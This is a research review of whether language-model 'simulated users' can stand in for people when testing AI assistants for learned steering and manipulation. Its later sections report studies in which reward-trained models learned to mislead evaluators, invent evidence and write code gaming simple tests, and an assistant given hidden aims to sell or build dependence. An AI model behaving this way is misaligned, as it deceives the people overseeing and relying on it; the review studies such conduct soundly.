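Giving a simulated user no preference is particularly hard. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated user's attitude to risk, or another target trait, and checked whether unrelated choices changed with it, such as the colour of a phone case. A scenario counted as a failure if the probabilities of the unrelated choice shifted by a total variation distance of more than 0.15. When the description stated a colour preference, or its equivalent for another trait, five open models failed in at most 3.6% of 477 scenarios. When it stated that the user had no preference, they failed in 37.7% to 76.3%. With long life stories, they still failed in 40.5% to 71.1%.

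The models often reported correctly that the user had no preference and then chose as if she had one, so asking them about the preference does not reveal the fault. In simulated investment decisions, Ren and colleagues measured how much more often risk-seeking users chose the riskier fund than cautious users did. The average difference was 95 percentage points when the riskier fund's brochure had a vivid colour and 69.5 points when the researchers swapped the colours, although the description said the user was indifferent to colour. Stating a definite preference stabilised the unrelated choices but could also weaken the response under study. With one set of stated preferences, Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of its response to the change in the target trait.

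Ren and colleagues changed the user's description rather than the assistant, so their failure rates don't apply directly to tests of assistants. But their results show that a description such as "has no strong political views" may not keep a simulated user's politics fixed.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. The answer to "What will this customer do at a price of 5 dollars?" depends on whether the price happens to be 5 dollars or a researcher set it at random. Their revised prompt, which stated that the price was random and that the customer didn't know this, reduced the prediction error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But it also told the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour, whereas the original told it to be a customer, so some of the improvement may come from that change of role.

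Training the simulator on randomised data addresses the cause of drift more directly, because random assignment breaks the link between the treatment and the kind of person who receives it. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on their own survey, in which each person saw random prices, and tested it on types of product it had not been trained on. The average error in purchase probability fell from 0.532 to 0.134, and to 0.113 when both the training and test prompts explained the randomisation. Adding ordinary Amazon purchase records to the training data raised the error to 0.233 without the explanation but only to 0.120 with it. The equivalent data for an assistant would be logs from A/B tests. But a purchase question is much simpler than a conversation, so improvements of this size may not carry over.

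A simulated user can also lose its character as a conversation goes on, whichever assistant it is talking to. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested five kinds of reminder on language models playing people with ADHD. All five slowed the loss, but none stopped it. The best one, an instruction about the specific behaviour that was fading, cut the later rate of decline by 87%. The loss can bias a comparison between two assistants if one holds longer conversations, because its users will have lost more of their character by the end.

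Even if the simulated users in both arms were identical, a difference between the runs would not show which feature of the assistant's replies caused it. A researcher might remove the flattery from a reply and rerun the conversation, but the new reply may also be shorter and less friendly. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that the effect of a feature is ill-defined if different ways of changing it produce different results. The researcher could specify the edit more narrowly, or try many rewrites and check whether the effect is stable across them.

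### Labels that give away the ending

Simulators trained on chat logs can also be biased by the labels used in training. Developers often have a language model read each finished conversation and label it, for example "the user ends up frustrated". They then train the simulator to write the user's messages given the label, so that a tester can ask for a frustrated user. But the old assistant's bad answers may have caused the frustration, in which case the simulator learns to write frustrated messages however good the next assistant is. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call this *look-ahead bias*, because the label brings information about the end of the old conversation into the user's earlier messages.

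Their example is an assistant that responds to a vague request by recommending one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so the share of logged conversations that ended in a purchase was

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

The simulator therefore learns to draw the label "buys" half the time and to write a customer who acts accordingly. If a new assistant always recommends the first item, real customers would buy 80% of the time, but simulated ones would still buy 50% of the time, because the label that determines whether they buy is drawn before the assistant replies.

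This kind of label could also hide steering. Suppose the two options were a pushy sales pitch, after which 80% of customers buy, and a neutral description, after which 20% do. If training taught the assistant to use the pitch every time, sales to real customers would rise by 30 points, but the simulator would show no change. User drift can cause the opposite error, an apparent effect where there is none.

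### Why longer conversations are harder to correct

In principle, a tester could correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to simulated conversations that real users of the new assistant would be more likely to produce. The weight for T turns is a product of one ratio per turn:

$$W_T=\rho_1\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_T,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{q_{\text{new}}(m_t\mid c_t,\ell)}{q_{\text{old}}(m_t\mid c_t,\ell)}$$

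Here m_t is the user's message at turn t, c_t is the conversation before it and ℓ is the label. The numerator is the probability of that message among real users of the new assistant whose conversations would get the same label, and the denominator is its probability in the simulator. Each ratio averages 1, so the weights do too, but multiplying them spreads them out. If the variance of the ratio is at least η at every turn, each turn multiplies the average squared weight by at least 1 + η. It follows that

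$$\mathrm{Var}(W_T)\ge(1+\eta)^T-1$$

For η = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.1 after one turn, about 1.6 after 10 turns and about 5.7 after 20. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted conversations carry as much information as n/(1 + Var) unweighted ones. A thousand simulated conversations of 20 turns would therefore be worth at most about 150 unweighted ones, and a thousand of 50 turns fewer than 10, because a few conversations would get nearly all the weight. Skipping the weights avoids this noise but leaves the bias, which running more conversations doesn't reduce.

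The bound holds only if the ratios vary at every turn, though Tennenholtz and colleagues present this growth as unavoidable whenever the new assistant differs from the old one. If the label records a purchase, and the two assistants differ only in how they say goodbye after it, the mismatch need not grow. The problem is worst when the assistants differ throughout the conversation in ways that affect the label, as a researcher testing for gradual steering would expect them to.

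To measure the growth, Tennenholtz and colleagues collected conversations in which real people shopped for shoes with assistants that had been given different instructions. They trained simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested them with four others. For a standard simulator trained on labels, the estimated variance of the weights rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five. They also used a simpler measure, the variance in the total number of words a user wrote. This was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in those with six or more turns. The 7.19 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 16.27.

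The simulator's averages were also wrong. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message, while the standard simulator wrote 25.4. Negative sentiment appeared in 11.9% of the real conversations and 26.8% of the simulated ones.

### Simulators that do not know the ending

One remedy is to use only traits fixed before the conversation, such as the user's age or what she wants to buy. These cannot contain information about what the assistant does later, but someone must record them beforehand. In their own experiments, Tennenholtz and colleagues had a language model infer each user's "cognitive profile" from the complete conversation. If a user said little because the old assistant took charge, the profile might describe her as passive, and the old assistant's behaviour would still influence the simulator.

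Alternatively, the simulator can update the user's state turn by turn. Before each message, it writes a short note on the user's mood, mental effort and intentions, based only on the conversation so far. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Real users' conversations averaged 4.3 turns, compared with 7.4 for a simulator trained on descriptions of the whole conversation and 4.8 for the turn-by-turn version. Other behaviour was still unrealistic. Real users gradually refined their requests in 48.4% of conversations, the turn-by-turn simulator in 30.2%, and the one it was meant to improve on in 28.7%.

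A tester who uses this method can't demand a particular ending. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest choosing a starting mood and a rule for how the user reacts, such as losing patience quickly when the assistant misunderstands. They ran 500 conversations with each of the four unfamiliar shoe-shop assistants and measured how often users became frustrated:

| Assistant | Real users | Label "ends frustrated" | Average-patience rule | Low-patience rule |
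|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

With the label, all four assistants looked equally bad. The low-patience rule separated them clearly, and the average-patience rule gave figures fairly close to those for real users. There are no separate figures for impatient real users, so we can't tell from the table whether the low-patience results are the right size. The same design would suit a steering test. A tester could start with a customer who is unsure about warranties, specify how easily she worries, and leave her final choice open.

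The remaining remedy is to give the simulator the assistant's standing instructions along with the conversation, both in training and when it is tested with a new assistant. Combined with turn-by-turn states, this brought the simulated users very close to the real ones with the terse assistant. The simulated users wrote 11.8 words per message, with 12.2% negative sentiment. This remedy relies on the simulator generalising correctly to instructions it was not trained on.

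This remedy is a poor fit for detecting learned steering. An assistant and its blind twin can have identical instructions and differ only in what training did to their networks, so the simulator can't infer the difference from the instructions. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that testers who can't see an assistant's instructions could summarise its observed behaviour on a "policy card". But steering can appear on the card only if someone has already noticed it. A card that described the assistant as pushing warranties could also bring back user drift, because the simulator might infer that such an assistant's customers are prone to worry.

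## How well do language-model users stand in for people?

Even if both arms of a simulated experiment contain the same customers, those customers may not behave like people. An experiment has *external validity* if its result holds for real users, and a simulated test for learned steering can lack it in two ways. The test can raise a false alarm if the assistant has learned a trick that works only on the simulator, such as a phrase that makes the simulated customer agree to anything. It can also miss real steering if people have a weakness that the simulator lacks, because training on the simulator never rewards the assistant for exploiting that weakness.

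The same simulator can cause both errors if it is easier to pressure than people but harder to fool. Since the start of 2026, several teams have measured such differences by giving people and language models the same task.

### People and their simulated twins

*PRISM-X* makes the most detailed comparison. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had described themselves for an earlier dataset, PRISM, and rated replies from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four assistants without knowing which was which:

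- the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
- the base model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings
- the base model fine-tuned on the same ratings in a way that also captured each person's own tastes
- a Llama model whose instructions described the person

Each person took part in four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent the same opening message to all four assistants, continued each conversation, then ranked and rated the assistants.

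On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the personalised fine-tuned assistant 5.8 points above the base model and the other fine-tuned assistant 4.3 points above it. The assistant whose instructions included a description of the person scored 3.6 points below the base model, largely because its replies were shorter.

Fine-tuning also raised the assistants' sycophancy by 0.50 points and their relationship-seeking by 0.63, as scored by GPT-5.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming to have shared the user's experiences. With reply length and the other traits held constant, people's ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.1 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking, and 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity. Training on real people's ratings can therefore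 push a model towards flattery and friendliness. But this fine-tuning compared alternative replies to the same message, so it did not reward the model for changing a person, and *PRISM-X* did not measure whether anyone changed.

GPT-4o then played a simulated twin of each participant, based on the person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI. In one condition, the twin read the person's own four conversations from a round and ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations first. *PRISM-X* compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of assistants that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

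| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Twin, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Twin, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings from the same round | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The twins predicted an individual's ranking only slightly better than chance. People's own ratings were far from perfectly consistent with their rankings, but they agreed with those rankings much more often than the twins' predictions did.

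Many of the twins' errors cancelled out over 1,855 rounds. The overall popularity of the four assistants, estimated from all the simulated rankings, had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human results. A correlation this high is easier to reach with only four assistants, two of which people clearly preferred to the others. The twins that read people's conversations recovered the large differences in popularity but put the two fine-tuned assistants, which were close in popularity, in the wrong order.

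Even this success depended on shuffling the list of assistants, because its order could otherwise have decided the winner. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first assistant listed highest in 44.9% of rounds and the last in only 7.2%. People showed only a mild preference for the last position.

For steering, how a user reacts to the assistant matters more. When an assistant became more relationship-seeking, people tended to become more so in their next message. The twins were friendly from the start and stayed that way however the assistant behaved. Each extra point of relationship-seeking was also associated with 12% higher odds that a person would rank an assistant first, but not with higher odds among twins that held their own conversations. Training an assistant on these twins' rankings would do little to reward acting like a friend, so a test could miss a kind of influence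 that real ratings encourage. These links are correlations, since nobody randomised how friendly the replies were.

The twins also raised different subjects from people. People brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration, while the twins more often brought up safer debates such as remote work and universal basic income. The twins' conversations about emotional wellbeing were especially similar to one another, although this was the subject on which people's conversations varied most. A tester looking for influence on political views or on people in distress would find few relevant conversations unless they wrote the opening situations. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the researchers note that newer simulation methods may do better.

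### Customers who make the task easy

Two studies replaced the simulated customer with people in τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests to an airline and an online shop. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as the customers in 165 tasks. The assistant, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

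The simulated customers made the work easier. They gave most of the necessary details at once, and when something went wrong they tended to politely try another approach, whereas a person might call the shop's policy ridiculous. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

Simulated users also tended to rate the assistant more generously than people did. On scales of three to five options, GPT-5.1 scored the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its own willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher. Zhou and colleagues describe the feedback as uniformly more positive, but GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. If simulated users rate every assistant as pleasant, those ratings provide little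 training signal, and a tactic that annoys people may go unpenalised.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined where such errors fall. GPT-4o played both the assistant and the customer in τ-bench's shopping tasks, five times each. The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks that failed in all five runs to tasks that succeeded in all five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did a random selection of these tasks with the same assistant. The calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates across the levels:

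$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

Here s_i is the success rate at level i, and w_i is that level's share of the tasks people did. For Americans the error was 15.1 percentage points. Their average success rate was 45.2%, close to the 50% with the simulated customer, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

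Some of this error comes from the way the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably not that hard. But that cannot explain why the errors differed between groups of people whose tasks came from the same pool:

| Group | Success with the assistant | Calibration error |
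|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator was therefore a worse substitute for some groups than for others. Results also depended on which model played the customer. Across all of τ-bench's shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who used different simulators for two versions of an assistant could therefore mistake the effect of the simulator for an effect of training.

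Neither study tested steering. The people in both were playing assigned roles, so a participant told to return a pair of shoes could not lose interest in returning them.

### Do simulated customers resist a sales pitch?

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, who could lose interest and were deciding whether to spend their own money. The data come from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of the customers were parents acting for their children, and 793 customers later paid. At up to three points in each conversation, Claude was given the customer's profile and the real messages so far, and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

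The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones among customers who bought, and 0.40 higher among those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, and their simulated counterparts in 13.5%. The simulated non-buyers were also nearly twice as likely to be considering a purchase (40.1% against 21.9%). Chen concludes that simulators fail specifically at playing customers who lose interest.

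But even a perfect simulator would do worse on non-buyers by this measure, because it doesn't know who will buy. Suppose that, after the same conversation, half the customers write messages that score 3 and later buy, while the other half write messages that score 1 and don't buy. A perfect simulator would write each kind of message half the time, so its average would be 2, which is 1 point too high for the non-buyers and 1 point too low for the buyers.

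Chen's simulator was too high for both buyers and non-buyers, so it overstated customers' interest on average. When Chen told it that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient, the average overstatement fell to about a fifth, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen takes this as evidence that prompting cannot solve the problem. However, a perfect simulator might show the same gap, in which case the prompt solved most of the problem.

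The uninstructed simulator would still mislead a tester. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45% of real ones. Pressure would look more effective than it is, and an assistant trained on such customers might learn to pitch more often than real sales would justify. The true gap may be larger, because the comparison covers only messages that real customers sent and leaves out people who stopped replying.

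### Pushing back against the assistant

Real users also resist when an assistant contradicts them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In each one, the assistant either challenged or endorsed a belief the user had stated. Huang compared the user's next message with one that GPT-6 Luna wrote from the same point. A message counted as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

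Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna did so after 27.1% of each. Its reaction depended much more on whether another language model judged the assistant's position to be correct:

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
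| Endorsed the user's view, which was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view, which was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row matters most for steering. When the assistant agreed with a false belief, real users usually accepted the agreement, but the simulated user often argued against the belief it was supposed to hold. In one case, a user claimed that nothing falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while GPT-6 Luna, simulating that user, explained why it was wrong. An assistant that wins people over by confirming their mistakes would get little reward from this simulator, so a test could miss the tactic.

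Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, tested on smaller samples, made a different error. They pushed back far more often than real users did, although their pushback rates differed between challenges and endorsements by about as much as real users' rates did. Sonnet pushed back after half of the challenges. When comparing two assistants, a simulator that overreacts equally to both is less of a problem than one that reacts to the wrong thing, because the equal excess cancels out when one assistant's rate is subtracted from the other's.

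Huang tried two remedies on GPT-6 Luna. Showing it real users' replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still reacted equally to challenges and endorsements. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, reduced how often it disputed endorsed false beliefs from 56.6% to 41.3%, still well above the human rate. The human figures are also limited, because nobody randomised whether the assistant challenged or endorsed people, and the comparison covers only users who replied.

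A developer can also train a simulator to resist pressure from an assistant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *UserLM-R1* that existing simulators give in too easily. They trained one to reason about its goals before each message and tested it on 220 cases in which an assistant used tactics such as false urgency or appeals to money already spent. On a measure of vulnerability to these tactics, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 when it replied without reasoning and 31.4 when it reasoned first. The trained version scored 14.1.

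The same model can therefore be very gullible or very stubborn, depending on how developers set it up. The study did not include people, so it cannot show which setting is realistic. People do fall for false urgency, so an assistant that exploits it would look harmless if the simulated users never fell for it.

### Relying on an answer

Some steering works by getting people to trust an assistant without checking. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models' choices with those of 50 people in an earlier experiment. Participants saw a question and the start of an AI system's answer, such as a phrase expressing confidence. They then decided whether to rely on the hidden answer or look up the answer themselves. The experiment covered five subjects and three levels of confidence, giving 15 reliance rates for the models to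 reproduce.

When the system answered college mathematics questions confidently, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 5.2% and Phi-3.5-mini 94.8%. When it answered hesitantly, people relied on it 14.6% of the time, Qwen never did, and Phi did 83.3% of the time. Because Qwen almost never relied on the system and Phi nearly always did, neither had much room to respond to a change in the assistant.

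Wang and Hu also tried larger models, measuring each model's probability of choosing to rely instead of sampling single answers. The most accurate, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average for the human reliance rates and by 8.3 points for the differences between subjects. Predicting no difference between subjects would have been off by only 4.6 points, and the researchers estimate that repeating the experiment with another 50 people would have been off by 3.5.

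Qwen2.5-72B's rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates, although they differed by 30.9 points on average. A rule that used only the wording and ignored the subject had a higher rank correlation, 0.94, because people rely much more on confident answers than on hesitant ones. The models in this study date from 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

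Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested twelve models on 30 findings from earlier research with people. One finding was that people reveal more about themselves on a casual-looking website than on an official one. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better. With some prompts and descriptions of the simulated person, a model scored above 95 on particular tests of behaviour.

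Those high scores are hard to take at face value because of how the study scored behaviour. If r is the rate of a behaviour in one condition divided by its rate in the other, in the direction found in people, the score for an r between 1 and 100 is

$$\text{score}=50+50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}$$

This formula does not include the size of the human effect. If 70% of simulated users disclosed something on the casual site and 50% on the official one, r would be 1.4 and the score 54, even if people had disclosed at exactly the same rates. A score above 95 requires one rate to be more than 63 times the other. Such a simulation gets the direction right, but its users switch almost completely from one behaviour to the other. The low averages are equally hard to interpret, because perfectly reproducing a modest human effect earns a score only slightly above 50.

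### Predicting how far someone's mind will change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested how well language models could predict a real person's change of belief from a finished conversation, which is an easier task than playing a user. Its PUPPET dataset contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

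GPT-4o had a hidden aim in four of the six conditions. Two of these conditions had a harmful aim, such as making the person dependent on AI or selling them something, and the other two had a beneficial one. In half of the conditions, GPT-4o also adapted its approach to the person's profile.

Four models predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, so the conversations contain information about how people's minds change. But the individual predictions were poor. Predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the real changes. GPT-4o's typical error was 20.0 points and Llama-3.1-70B's was 21.9. Giving the models the person's profile made no consistent difference.

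The models predicted averages better. GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 points, and Llama overestimated it by 2.8. An error that was the same for two assistants would cancel when comparing them. But Llama's predictions were worse when GPT-4o had a harmful aim, because Llama overestimated the change, so it would tend to exaggerate the difference between a manipulative assistant and a well-meaning one.

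Tools for detecting manipulation were even worse at predicting its effect. Of nine scores from earlier work on detecting deception and manipulation, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change (0.14). A conversation can contain recognisable manipulation without affecting the person. All these results come from ratings immediately after a conversation, so they don't show whether the changes lasted.

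### Training on simulated users, then testing on people

The most direct check is to train an assistant with simulated users and see whether people notice any improvement. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a larger Qwen model told to role-play a person. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Two other language models scored each finished conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward.

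The researchers then recruited 283 people online and assigned each of them a writing task, such as a blog post, for which they picked the topic from a list. Each person talked to two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time. This table compares their choices with the scores from simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100. The unfamiliar simulator was a further model fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, which none of the assistants had trained with:

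| Assistant | Score with the role-player | Score with the unfamiliar simulator | Preferred by people to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-player raised its score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but people could not tell the trained assistant from the original. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced an improvement that people noticed.

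Suh and colleagues suggest testing an assistant with simulators it has not trained with, to check whether it has only learned one simulator's quirks. The table supports this only in part. The assistant that people preferred also did better with the unfamiliar simulator. But the role-player's assistant showed a 12-point gain with that simulator that it did not show with people. The same two models judged all the simulated conversations, so both assistants may have learned what those judges score highly. A steering test that changes the simulator but keeps the judge could repeat this mistake. The human test also covered only three kinds of writing task, while the simulated conversations covered many more.

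Making the role-player more realistic helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real WildChat requests, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. This rose to 61.3% when the role-player started from real opening messages and had a description of its character, and to 68.4% when the fine-tuned simulator replaced the role-player. Using a larger model as the role-player did not help significantly, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the figure to 75.0%. Real messages seem to contain information about users that a more capable model does not supply through role-play alone.

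### Simulators trained to sound like users

Simulators trained on real messages often stray from the task. In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou and colleagues, four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The researchers attribute the specialised models' low scores to difficulty following complex instructions.

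*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes a user simulator called UserLM-2.0. The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama model on real users' messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying everything the user wanted and for sounding real. A small network, trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, scored how real the simulator sounded. When this network stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in shorter conversations, so the researchers retrained the network every 25 steps.

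UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, which Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned. A valid conversation had to end properly, avoid basic faults, cover at least 80% of what the user wanted and sound natural enough to fool at least one of three detectors. The last requirement was lenient, but GPT-5.6 Sol met it in only 10.2% of conversations when prompted to play the user.

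Gul and colleagues did not test persuasion, and a simulator that sounds like a person may not be persuaded as a person would be. A simulator trained on WildChat has also learned mostly from people talking to assistants that were trying to answer their questions. If an assistant learns a new way to influence people, WildChat may contain few examples of how people respond to it. Suh and colleagues raise the related concern that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant it talks to.

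### Finding, ranking and measuring

Simulated users still have advantages. A tester can run thousands of conversations, repeat them with one thing changed, and try out a badly trained assistant without exposing anyone to it. How much unrealistic users distort the result depends on what the tester wants to find out.

Differences between simulated users and people matter least when the aim is to find behaviours worth investigating. If an assistant learns to hide failed bookings from a simulated customer, the tester has a specific tactic to look for in real conversations or to try on consenting volunteers. The simulator need not be typical, as long as some person might react the same way. Using several simulators with different weaknesses helps, such as one that gives in to pressure and one that doesn't object when the assistant agrees with its mistakes. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence,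 because the simulators may all lack a weakness that people have.

Ranking assistants requires more realistic simulation. *PRISM-X* supports using simulated users to identify large differences in what people prefer, if the order of the assistants is random and the results come from many conversations. But Suh and colleagues found that a simulator can show a large improvement where people see none. Neither study ranked assistants by how much they changed people's beliefs or choices. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. To measure steering, those people would also need to report their beliefs or choices, since people can like an assistant that doesn't change their minds.

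The evidence does not support using simulated users to measure the size of an effect. If an assistant leads 13 percentage points more simulated customers to buy a warranty than its blind twin does, the difference among real customers could be much larger, much smaller or zero. Language models can still make a human study slightly more precise. Suppose a company asks a million users to rate a statement before a conversation, but only a random 1,000 of them to rate it again afterwards. It could predict the missing answers from the conversations and use the 1,000 real ones to correct the predictions. If the predictions had GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, the estimate of the average change would be about as precise as one from

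$$\frac{1000}{1-0.46^2}\approx 1270$$

real answers. The predictions for nearly a million people would be worth about 270 extra answers to the second question.

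## What have experiments with people found, in one session and over weeks?

To detect learned steering in experiments with people, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their training. Most experiments instead change a trained model's internal settings or instructions. They measure how much a behaviour can influence people, but not whether training on people's reactions would have produced that behaviour.

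### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, varied the training to find out whether training on human approval makes a model right more often or only better at convincing people that it is right.

In the reading task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether they were judging a model from before or after training.

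The researchers trained two models for the reading task. One learned from a network that predicted which replies users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, would prefer. The other learned from a network that imitated people's judgements of arguments for an answer. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

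| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before | After | All judgements in error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the trained version didn't gain by failing on questions that were harder to check. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they had not become careless.

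The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented better evidence for them. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program fooled people although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

Some of the extra errors look more like confusion than persuasion. For the model trained on judgements of arguments, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, about a third of the extra errors came from evaluators rejecting correct answers. By the same calculation, almost all of the extra errors for the other two models came from evaluators approving wrong answers.

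Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models were right more often, and when they were wrong they misled people far less. Such a model resembles a blind twin, because an evaluator's opinion cannot change whether an answer is correct. The comparison suggests that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the other models to mislead people.

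This is close to learned steering, since the models changed what evaluators believed and approval depends on that belief. But no evaluator took part in the training. The models learned to satisfy a network or a pair of tests, and what they learned also worked on people. The evaluators also had no personal stake in the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that training on approval changes what people want.

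Looking for deception inside the network could be a shortcut, but one method that does this did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead by itself. The same method had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage its code.

In more recent experiments, researchers deliberately trained models to persuade. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, chatbots with this training were up to 51% more convincing than those without it. Arguments full of facts persuaded people most, but those with more information tended to be less accurate. Training can therefore make a model better at changing people's political opinions, at least when developers aim for that.

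### Setting a model's friendliness like a dose

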